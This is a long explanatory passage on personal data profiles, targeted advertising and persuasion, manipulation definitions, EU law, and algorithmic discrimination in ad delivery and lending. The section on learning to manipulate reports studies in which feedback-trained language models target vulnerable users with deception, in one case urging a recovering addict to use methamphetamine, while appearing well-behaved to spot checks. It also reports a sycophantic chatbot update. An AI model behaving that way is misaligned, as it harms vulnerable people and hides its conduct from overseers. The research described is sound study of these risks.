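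Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. This suggests that people often work out their motives from general ideas about human behaviour, as a stranger would, instead of observing them directly. The people in the email study who ranked urgency above effort may have done the same.

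A shop that moved the stockings around would discover the position effect, though its customers would still deny it. The shop would understand the cause of their choices better than they did, but it would be wrong to infer that they wanted the right-hand pair. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people usually know more than observers do about their own feelings and plans. Their evidence counts against people's explanations of their choices much more than against Moran's claim about decisions.

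Philosophers have also accused each other of not knowing themselves. The New World's *Everyday Philosophy* quotes David Hume's verdict on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had promised an exact self-portrait in his *Confessions*: "nobody knows himself less". Hume wasn't a neutral judge, though, because he had fallen out with Rousseau.

### When a profile is worth reading

Even if profiles can correct people about some things, Leuenberger (2024) says in *Track Thyself?* that whether people should consult them depends on the kind of self-knowledge the profiles provide.

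*Impersonal* self-knowledge consists of facts you discover about yourself, such as your heart rate. Technology supplies a lot of it, though Leuenberger warns that its quality tends to be especially poor for marginalised groups. *Critical* self-knowledge requires you to examine such facts and decide what they mean to you. Being French, for example, may be central to one person's identity and irrelevant to another's. Leuenberger thinks that information from technology usually makes critical self-knowledge harder to gain. A recommendation without an explanation gives people little to examine.

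*Relational* self-knowledge is knowing how others define you, so even an inaccurate profile can be valuable. Hazem Salem learned from his Kroger file that the company classes him as "non-loyal", which may explain why he misses out on discounts. The file also wrongly identifies him as a woman, an error he couldn't challenge until he saw it. Leuenberger therefore argues for transparency, above all when algorithms help to make decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or bail.

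### Did Netflix know first?

The journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual in her second year at university. According to PinkNews' *Netflix, Spotify and TikTok ‘knew journalist was bisexual before she did’* (2023), Netflix had begun recommending films about relationships between women months earlier. Spotify suggested "sapphic" playlists, and TikTok showed her many videos by bisexual creators. House says she had never searched for such content.

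Netflix's recommender predicts what people will play. It may have matched House's viewing to that of people who watch series with lesbian storylines, without anyone at the company recording her orientation. It didn't predict that she would come to call herself bisexual, or when. If she had continued to consider herself straight, nobody would have counted the recommendations as a mistake.

Brown adds that people can easily imagine the wrong reason for a recommendation. In Brown's example, a man concludes from his feed that he behaves like other LGBTQ+ people, when the system may be responding to his address in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood where many of them live. House could have received some of her recommendations because they were popular with students in her town.

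Stories like hers are also a biased sample. Suppose 10,000 young women consider themselves straight, and 300 of them later realise that they are bisexual. The table compares two imaginary recommenders:

| Women who get a noticeable run of lesbian or bisexual storylines | Of the 300 | Of the other 9,700 |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender has no information about orientation | 30 (10%) | 970 (10%) |
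| The recommender has some information | 90 (30%) | 970 (10%) |

Under either system, dozens of women would have a story like House's. The 970 others would have little reason to remember what Netflix suggested, and no journalist would interview them about it. Even with the better system, only about 8 percent of the women who got these recommendations would later realise they were bisexual.

Three services made similar suggestions to House, which is stronger evidence than a suggestion from one service would be. But they may all have responded to the same tastes, and once she knew she was bisexual she had a reason to look back for signs. Global Player's *Did big tech know I was gay before I did?* describes her trying to reconstruct her data years later. To test this properly, researchers would save many people's recommendations, ask them at the time how they see their orientation, and ask again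 a few years later.

The recommendations might also have influenced her. INTO's *Netflix probably knows your sexuality even before you do* suggests that watching these series may have hastened her realisation, and Brown assumes that her feed prompted it. House herself describes the realisation as separate from the recommendations. One person's memories can't settle this, but researchers have tested whether a message that people believe is based on their behaviour can change how they see themselves.

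### Advertisements as labels

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies of this. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one in which 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". All the students saw the same advertisement, but the researchers told some that it was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on facts such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

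Students who thought their browsing had triggered the advertisement were more likely to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also keener than the other two groups to buy a discount voucher. Students who thought the advertisement was based on their age and gender were no keener than those who got no explanation.

The students might have trusted a targeted advertisement to match their tastes without changing their view of themselves. Another of the experiments is harder to explain that way, because people who believed that an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product was based on their behaviour saw themselves as greener and were more willing to donate to an environmental cause. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers compare this to an older finding that people who were called "charitable" after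 donating were more likely to donate again.

Summers and colleagues found no such effect when the label didn't fit. Advertisements for outdoor products didn't make people with no interest in the outdoors feel outdoorsy. The researchers say this shows that targeting must be accurate, but they hadn't matched the advertisements to anyone's browsing, so the label only had to be plausible. The New Republic reports on a 2002 Japanese study in which people took bogus personality tests, tended to believe the results, and then behaved accordingly.

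Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, used a similar design with 120 students, who handed over their Instagram data. Most then saw an advertisement for fitness classes, with either a friendly caption or one that began "Being at home all day is no excuse to be lazy!" Petro told half of them that an algorithm had chosen it for them, and the other half that the system had failed and picked it at random. The students then rated their own appearance from 1 to 4:

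| Caption | Told it was personalised | Told it was random |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Insulting | 2.01 | 2.62 |

The insulting advertisement seems to have hurt people's self-image when they thought it was meant for them. But neither group differed significantly from the students who saw no advertisement and averaged 2.35. The students also didn't find the insulting advertisement any more personalised when Petro told them it was, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

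In the friendly version, which is closer to the original experiments, people accepted that the advertisement was personalised, but their self-image hardly changed. Petro measured a different trait, so this is a failure to extend the original finding rather than a direct replication, and each group had only about 24 people. People's opinion of their looks may also be harder to shift than their opinion of their taste in restaurants. Petro cites a more encouraging 2018 study by French, in which career recommendations based on women's Facebook data influenced how the women saw themselves.

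There is only thin evidence that a believable label can briefly change how people see themselves, and none of these experiments shows a lasting change. The effect also depends on people knowing, or at least thinking, that their behaviour triggered the advertisement, and Ohio State University notes that few people recognise the small blue icon advertisers use to disclose this.

Even a small effect could distort tests of a profile's accuracy. Suppose a company wrongly classifies Ben as outdoorsy and shows him advertisements for hiking boots. He starts to think of himself as a bit of a hiker and rates himself 5 out of 7 for outdoorsiness, instead of the 4 he would have given before. His answer now agrees better with the profile, although the company has learned nothing new about him. To avoid this, researchers would need Ben's answers from before he saw the advertisements.

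## Using profiles to persuade and manipulate

A profile can help a company change what people do as well as predict it. Suppose a betting company's records show that late on paydays, Ben bets far more than he plans to. The company could remind him of his spending limit, or it could send him a free bet at eleven that evening.

### Persuasion, good service and manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2018), shortens this to "hidden influence". Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons a person can weigh, and coercion removes their acceptable alternatives.

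By this definition, the free bet is manipulation. Ben can see the offer, but he can't see that the company chose the hour because he tends to lose control then. The oat milk coupon is just good service, because although Hazem Salem may not know how Kroger picked it, it exploits no weakness and saves him money on something he buys anyway. A useful check is whether the influence would still work if the company explained it. "We sent you this now because you usually overspend on payday" would probably put Ben off.

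Susser and colleagues think manipulation is wrong because it undermines people's autonomy, their ability to make their own decisions about their lives. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so whether a technology reduces autonomy has to be tested.

In *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021), Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't care whether their method helps the other person see good reasons. The influence doesn't have to be hidden. By this definition, if the betting company tries a hundred messages and keeps whichever one brings in the most bets, it manipulates Ben even if it publishes its exact method.

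This definition suits automated systems better, because nobody at the company has to know what Ben's weakness is. But it would also count much ordinary advertising as manipulation, because most advertisers keep whichever version sells best. The hidden-influence definition is too narrow, since a company might escape it by disclosing a method that still works on people who know about it.

### Message, moment and offer

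A profile gives a company three main ways to influence someone:

| What the company chooses | Helpful use | Exploitative use |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Explains a pension using examples from Anna's job | Tells an anxious customer that her children will suffer if she doesn't buy insurance |
| Moment | Reminds Ben of his spending limit on payday | Sends him a free bet when he usually loses control |
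| Offer | Suggests a cheaper phone contract that fits his use | Advertises an expensive loan to someone who has just missed a payment |

Matching a message to someone's personality is difficult because digital traces predict personality only weakly. Choosing when to send it mostly requires a record of when the person took the same action before, which companies often have. I therefore expect timing to influence people more than personality matching does, but most of the research is about messages, which outside researchers can vary without a company's data.

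### Personality-matched advertisements

The best-known field test is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to pick pages whose fans were unusually extraverted, such as "Making People Laugh", or unusually introverted, such as "Stargate". They then showed women associated with these pages advertisements for a British beauty retailer, some designed for extraverts and some for introverts.

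| Audience | Advertisement designed for | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverts | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverts | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |

Women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatching one. That is a big difference for the retailer, which, on the study's figures, paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matching and £12.70 with mismatching. But matching produced roughly five extra purchases per 100,000 women, and more than 99.98 percent of the women in every group bought nothing.

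In a second experiment, people were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app if its advertisement matched their openness to experience. Nearly all of this effect came from people low in openness. A third experiment promoted a puzzle game to an audience the researchers had inferred to be introverted. The line "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" produced about 15 percent more installs than the company's usual text, which promised "intense action".

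Matz and colleagues call these estimates conservative because they used a single Like per person instead of a full profile. They also warn that someone could use the method to aim casino advertisements at people whose traits make them prone to gambling problems.

### Did Facebook choose the buyers?

In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the experiments didn't assign people to advertisements at random. The experimenters chose the target audiences, but Facebook's software, which is designed to find the people most likely to respond, selected who within each audience saw which advertisement.

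This could create a false effect. Suppose half of the extraverts are keen shoppers, 2 percent of whom will buy the product whichever advertisement they see, and the other half are occasional shoppers, 1 percent of whom will. Facebook finds that keen shoppers click on the lively advertisement, so it shows that advertisement to three keen shoppers for every occasional one, and the quiet advertisement to three occasional shoppers for every keen one. The lively advertisement then sells to 1.75 percent of the people who see it and the quiet one to 1.25 percent. The lively one appears 40 percent more effective, although the choice of advertisement did not affect who bought the product.

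In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers accept that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but argue that they are unlikely to explain these results. One point in their favour is that the lively advertisement did better among extraverts and the quiet one among introverts. To produce this pattern, Facebook would have had to find better customers for the matching advertisement in both audiences.

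That is more plausible than it sounds, because a system that predicts responses could easily pick up on the same tastes the researchers were using. Two details in the published figures also fit the objection. In the beauty campaign, matching advertisements got no more clicks than mismatching ones, but the people who clicked on the matching ones were more likely to buy (4.6 percent against 3.0 percent). The message may have put them in the mood to buy, or they may have been keener shoppers to begin with. In the crossword campaign, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatching one only 8,926. An even random split would have given similar numbers, though different budgets might explain the gap.

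*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) uses later data from Meta to measure how common the problem is. The team, which includes Gordon, one of the three critics, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared different campaigns. The audiences differed noticeably, by more than 0.2 standard deviations, in 22 percent of the comparisons of user characteristics. The figure was 0.16 percent in tests that compared people eligible to see a campaign with a random group from whom Meta withheld it. Four of the five authors work for Meta, although the result counts against using the company's tool to study persuasion.

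Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in the few tests where every setting was the same for both advertisements, so better field experiments are possible. The retailer may not care whether the message or the delivery produced the sale, since it makes the same money either way. The difference matters for the claim about manipulation, because finding people who are ready to buy is much less worrying than changing what they decide.

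### Arguments written for one person

Experiments with language models avoid the delivery problem because researchers can decide exactly who gets which message. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person's opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent got six facts about the person, including their age, education and political affiliation. Everyone rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

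GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent compared with human opponents who had no such facts. Both the opponent and the information differed in that comparison. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 22 percent against the same baseline, so adding the facts multiplied the odds by 1.812/1.219, or about 1.49.

The paper originally reported this second difference as statistically significant, but it no longer was after the researchers corrected a calculation error in September 2026. Their *Author Correction* (2026) puts the effect of the facts anywhere from a 3 percent decrease in the odds to a 128 percent increase. The study therefore doesn't establish whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Human debaters who got the facts did no better than those who didn't.

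*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a larger test with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote each person a 200-word message about one of four political issues, such as sanctions on China. Some messages were tailored to the person's own characteristics, some were tailored to incorrect ones, and some were the best general argument GPT-4 could produce.

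| Message | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| Tailored to incorrect characteristics | 3.12 points |
| Tailored to the person's own characteristics | 4.83 points |
| Best general message | 6.20 points |

Tailored messages did no better than the general message, and on China they did significantly worse (7.29 points against 11.94). Using nine characteristics was no better than using one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on crude ideas of what people such as young Democrats think, which could put off the real people in those groups.

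The biggest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Personal information added only 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Telling the model to give facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the 8.34 points from a basic instruction.

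### Why the studies disagree

The correction removes part of the disagreement, since a study with 150 debates per type of opponent would not detect a true effect as small as 0.43 points. The choice of comparison explains more of it. In Hackenburg and Margetts's table, tailored messages look 55 percent better than messages tailored to the wrong person, but 22 percent worse than a good general message. Neither difference is statistically significant, but they show how the same message can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. The beauty campaign compared matching with mismatching advertisements, which makes tailoring look better than a comparison with a good general advertisement would. A company deciding whether to build profiles should compare tailored advertisements with its best general one.

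The kind of personal data might matter too. Teeny and Matz argued in a letter that facts like age and gender are too simple and that psychological characteristics would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts answer in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that demographic facts strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have them. The later British study didn't use personality data, but it weakens the letter's explanation a bit because its models also got each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and the effect was still tiny.

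Studies that do use personality often find larger effects, but they measure what people say rather than what they do. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay $33 more for an iPhone when the advertisement was written for extraverts, though they didn't have to buy it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) asked people to rate how persuasive advertisements were. It cites a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which means the ratings account for about 17 percent of the variation in those attitudes or intentions.

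The iPhone study also used people's own questionnaire scores, which a company seldom has. If a company's predictions correlate at 0.22 with those scores, as Perla and colleagues' review suggests, a customer whose *predicted* extraversion is one standard deviation higher will on average be only 0.22 standard deviations more extraverted. The $33 then falls to about $7, assuming that the profile affects the price only through extraversion.

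Finally, a model can adapt to someone during a conversation without having a profile of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message from it. When Anna disagrees with a chatbot, she tells it what worries her, so it can adapt to her by its second reply. A profile adds less when the person is already supplying the information.

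### Experiments from 2026

The newest experiments mostly support the view that tailoring is unreliable. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read experts' advice about a flood barrier in an invented city, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Some versions of the assistant explained everything with analogies from the person's job or hobbies, and some were warm, with praise and emojis. The neutral version was the most persuasive. In every version, most people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, so the assistant could persuade people without a profile.

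The personalised assistant openly tailored its arguments, using phrases like "Let me explain it based on your background in" nursing, which may have seemed forced. A company that tailored its arguments to a nurse without saying so might be more persuasive.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals brought in more donations than general ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised with incorrect information consistently did worse than general ones. A company that wrote to Salem as a childless woman who wants a cruise would probably do better without a profile.

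*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has data on a person's state in the moment, rather than a profile of them. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In some conversations, the headset secretly passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. They rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had this data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

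I wouldn't conclude from this that the chatbot could read people's feelings. Whenever it had the heartbeat data, it also had instructions to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. The instructions alone might have helped, perhaps by making it more assertive, since it asked fewer questions in those conversations. Giving it someone else's heartbeat data with the same instructions would separate the two explanations. With 24 participants, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

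Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot lower, and the advantage from sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear evidence that the chatbot became worse at changing their opinions. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports a similar result for political advertisements matched to people's openness. If this holds up, influence can be disclosed without becoming much less effective, which is a problem for definitions of manipulation and laws that require the influence to be hidden.

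### Learning to manipulate without being told

In all these experiments, somebody set out to persuade. A system can also learn to influence people because influence happens to increase its reward.

Suppose a video service offers Anna ten videos a night. If it sticks to her current tastes, she watches six. It could instead show her angry political videos for the first ten nights. She watches only three a night during that time, but she gradually gets hooked, and from the eleventh night she watches eight. Over 100 nights, the first plan gets 600 views and the second gets 30 + 720 = 750. A system designed only to get the next click will choose the first plan, while one designed to maximise total views over any period longer than 25 nights will choose the second, even if nobody programmed it to change her tastes.

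Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They used past behaviour to train a model of how people's preferences change, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change them. They also penalised recommenders for pushing preferences outside a range considered safe, which could be based on how tastes would drift without the system's interference. This avoided manipulative behaviour while keeping some engagement, but the users were simulated. Someone also still has to decide which changes are safe, since Anna might be glad that a service got her into opera.

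A chatbot that learns from users' approval has a similar incentive, and it can learn to treat people differently. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 users are easily manipulated. An honest answer gets a thumbs-up from 60 percent of each group, while a manipulative answer gets one from 90 percent of the 20 but only 20 percent of the rest.

| Strategy | Thumbs-up from the 20 | Thumbs-up from the other 980 | Total |
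|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Manipulative only with the 20 | 18 | 588 | 606 |

Training favours the last strategy if the chatbot can identify the 20 users, which a stored profile makes easier. The behaviour is also hard to catch because average approval rises by only 1 percent. Someone who checks one conversation from each of 50 random users has a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the 20.

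In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of these users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. In one example, a model playing a therapist encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine. Extra safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

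A milder version has appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This shows that training on user approval can make a deployed chatbot try to please people, but not that the chatbot singled out vulnerable users.

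In a study of real conversations with chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot then used those predictions to choose from at least 12 possible replies each time. For the openly available models they tested, this added 2.32 points to the change in opinion. The chatbots also made more factual claims. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive had the side effect of making their claims less accurate.

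So there is an incentive to change people's tastes, and models can learn to act on it. How often commercial recommenders do this is unknown, because finding out would require following randomly chosen groups of users for months, which few besides the companies can do.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One part of the ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

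The beauty campaign would almost certainly be legal, since buying a lipstick isn't a significant harm. A chatbot that talked an addict into taking drugs would be much more likely to fall under the ban. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objective, so a company can't defend itself simply by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. But the phrase "purposefully manipulative" is hard to apply to a technique that a model learned in training and no human chose.

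Another part of Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Ben's habit of betting too much on payday doesn't obviously come from any of these, unless he is also deep in debt. Many other weaknesses a profile can reveal, such as loneliness or impatience, also fall outside the list.

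A regulator would also struggle to prove that Ben wouldn't otherwise have placed the bet. Ideally, it would compare people who got the late-night offer with similar people who didn't, but that takes an experiment that the betting company could easily run and an outsider can't.

Other EU laws cover parts of the gap. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Rules that took full effect in October 2025 let advertisers target online political ads with personal data only if the person provided the data and explicitly agreed to that use. These rules limit profiling directly, so enforcing them doesn't require proof that a particular message changed a vote.

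The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, meant to address manipulative and addictive design, as well as personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so any new duties are unlikely to apply for some years.

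## Discrimination and individual pricing

Companies also use profiles to decide who hears about a job and how much a customer pays. People who do worse out of these decisions seldom find out, because they can't see the advertisements and prices that others get.

### Why deleting someone's sex doesn't help much

Many countries forbid employers, landlords and lenders from treating people differently because of *protected attributes*, such as sex or race. If a company deletes these attributes from its profiles to comply, the remaining data usually still contains *proxies*, harmless-looking details that stand in for the missing attributes.

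Suppose a video service has 1,000 male and 1,000 female users, and an employer pays it to show a job advertisement to the 1,000 people most likely to click. In the past, 10 percent of men and 5 percent of women clicked on advertisements like this one. A model that knows everyone's sex will pick all the men. If the service deletes that information, the model can still see who follows a football channel:

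| | Men | Women | Expected clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow football | 800 | 200 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 9% |
| Don't follow football | 200 | 800 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 6% |

The model picks the football followers, so the audience is 80 percent male. Football has nothing to do with the job in this example, and among people of the same sex, those who follow the channel click at the same rate as those who don't. Following the channel predicts clicks only because it is correlated with sex.

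If the service had three separate clues as informative as football, it could pick everyone with at least two of them and get an audience that is about 90 percent male. Real profiles contain hundreds of clues. Deleting the most obvious ones helps a little, but almost everything people watch or buy is slightly related to their sex, so deleting every proxy would leave the model with very little data.

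The low click rate for women may come from skewed training data. If the earlier advertisements all showed men in hard hats, women had less reason to click.

An advertising auction can then turn a moderate difference in interest into a large difference in who sees the advertisement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta ranks the advertisements competing for a user. Meta multiplies each advertiser's bid by the probability that the user will respond, then adds a score for quality. Suppose the employer bids $10 a click, and Meta predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. Ignoring quality, the advertisement is worth $0.20 when the user is a man and $0.10 when the user is a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth $0.15 for everyone, Meta shows the job advertisement to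 all of the men and none of the women. Ten of the 1,000 women would have clicked on it, but they never see it. Meta also collects no new data on how women respond, so it won't notice if its prediction for them was too low.

### Lumberjacks, cashiers and taxi drivers

Real auctions are less extreme because rivals' bids vary, but the effect is large enough for outsiders to measure. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and bidding strategy, and asked Facebook to show all the advertisements to the same audience.

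| Advertisement | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

All the advertisements faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition can't explain these differences. Facebook must have responded to the advertisements' content. In another experiment, the researchers made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square. The audience was still about 60 percent men for pictures with stereotypically male subjects, and about 45 percent men for those with stereotypically female subjects. People can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had presumably classified the images and used the results to choose who saw them.

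The audience for identical advertisements also varied with the budget, from over 55 percent men when it was very low to under 45 percent when it was high. This is probably because more advertisers compete for women, which makes men cheaper to reach. A small employer who wants to reach everyone may therefore reach mostly men.

Advertisements for cheap houses to buy reached an audience that was about 49 percent white, compared with 27 percent for luxury rentals. These housing results are harder to interpret because the researchers had to estimate race from users' locations and don't know which feature of the advertisements caused the gap.

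*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), an earlier study by Imana and two of the same colleagues, partly answers a possible defence of Facebook, that more men than women want to be lumberjacks. It compares jobs that require the same qualifications. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but Instacart already had a higher proportion of women. Facebook showed Instacart's advertisement to relatively more women, whereas LinkedIn showed no such skew. Qualifications can't explain Facebook's result, though women might still have been more interested in Instacart. Even then, the skew would have made it harder for an employer like Domino's to recruit more women.

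### Meta's settlement with the US government

In 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age or gender. The agreement did not change the delivery software, and Ali and colleagues warned that it could give that software more influence, because advertisers would choose broader audiences. The agreement was also a practical test of whether deleting protected attributes removes bias. Imana and colleagues report that a later audit of Facebook's lookalike tools, including the version designed for these advertisements, still found demographic bias.

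The US Department of Justice then addressed ad delivery. In a 2022 settlement over housing advertisements, Meta paid a $115,054 fine, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The settlement provided for court oversight until June 2026.

The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. If men should get half of the views but get only 40 percent, the *variance* is 10 percent, which is the share of views that would have to move from women to men. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the bids for particular users. Meta had to keep the variance by gender below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by race below 10 percent for 81 percent of them. Meta estimates race from people's surnames and postal codes.

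The part that adjusts the bids receives an embedding of each user and the latest variance, but not anyone's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the effect is the same as using those attributes directly. So the proxies that cause the skew can also help correct it, if the company measures race and gender somewhere.

Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical advertisements for things like golf and hair products. They switched it on for one advertisement in each pair by labelling it as housing. The variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 tests without the system and below 10 percent in all 18 with it. Audiences were already mostly balanced by gender. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target by averaging the audiences of the corrected advertisements, which makes those advertisements look closer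 to the target than they may have been. But the corrected advertisements for golf and hair products reached similar audiences, so the correction seems real.

The corrected advertisements also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12 percent. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. This is *levelling down*, in which a company achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

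The settlement's measure also has loopholes. It counts views, so an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as balanced. It also gives every advertisement equal weight, however many views it gets. Imana and colleagues used political advertisements as a stand-in and calculated that Meta could exempt the largest 19 percent of advertisements and leave 79 percent of all views uncorrected. They don't claim that Meta does this.

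Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but it seems to have much less effect there. The audience for the hair product advertisement was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system, 55 to 60 percent Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and 43 to 44 percent Black when it was labelled as housing. This comparison used only one advertisement with three audiences, but the results were consistent.

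### The Dutch and French rulings

European campaigners have focused on job ads. Global Witness, a human rights group, paid Facebook to run ads for real vacancies, with neutral wording and pictures. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm representing the complainants in the Dutch complaint, women accounted for 97 percent of views of the receptionist ads, and men for 96 percent of views of the mechanic ads.

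On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The Institute called this *indirect discrimination*, a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Its reasoning could help other complainants, because Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination that Meta then had to disprove, even though Global Witness couldn't see inside the algorithm. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and correct it.

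In Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation that joined the complaint, said Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender. So gender may have influenced delivery directly as well as through proxies. The advertisements also reached some age groups more than others, but the Institute didn't find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

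France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025, and Meta rejected it, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender gave Meta three months to fix the problem but can only recommend changes. The Dutch Institute's rulings aren't binding either, so complainants would need a court or a regulator with stronger powers to force Meta to act.

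### Judging borrowers by their phones

Lenders can use proxies too. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) examines about 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. For each order, the shop recorded ten simple facts that people reveal by visiting a website and registering, including their device type, their email provider, the time of day and whether they mistyped their email address. The researchers compared how well these facts and an ordinary credit score predicted who would fail to pay.

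| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.683 |
| Ten facts from the website | 0.696 |
| Both | 0.736 |

The ten facts did slightly better than the credit score, even though they cost the shop almost nothing. Combining the two helped because they mostly flagged different customers. The facts also worked for customers with no credit score, so they could help a young person or a recent immigrant get credit for the first time.

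But some of these facts are proxies for income. People who ordered from an Apple device defaulted less often than Android users, and owning an iPhone is a fairly good sign of having money. In a country where one ethnic group is poorer than another, a lender that favoured iPhone owners would favour the richer group without asking about ethnicity. The study measured defaults, so it can't show how large this effect would be.

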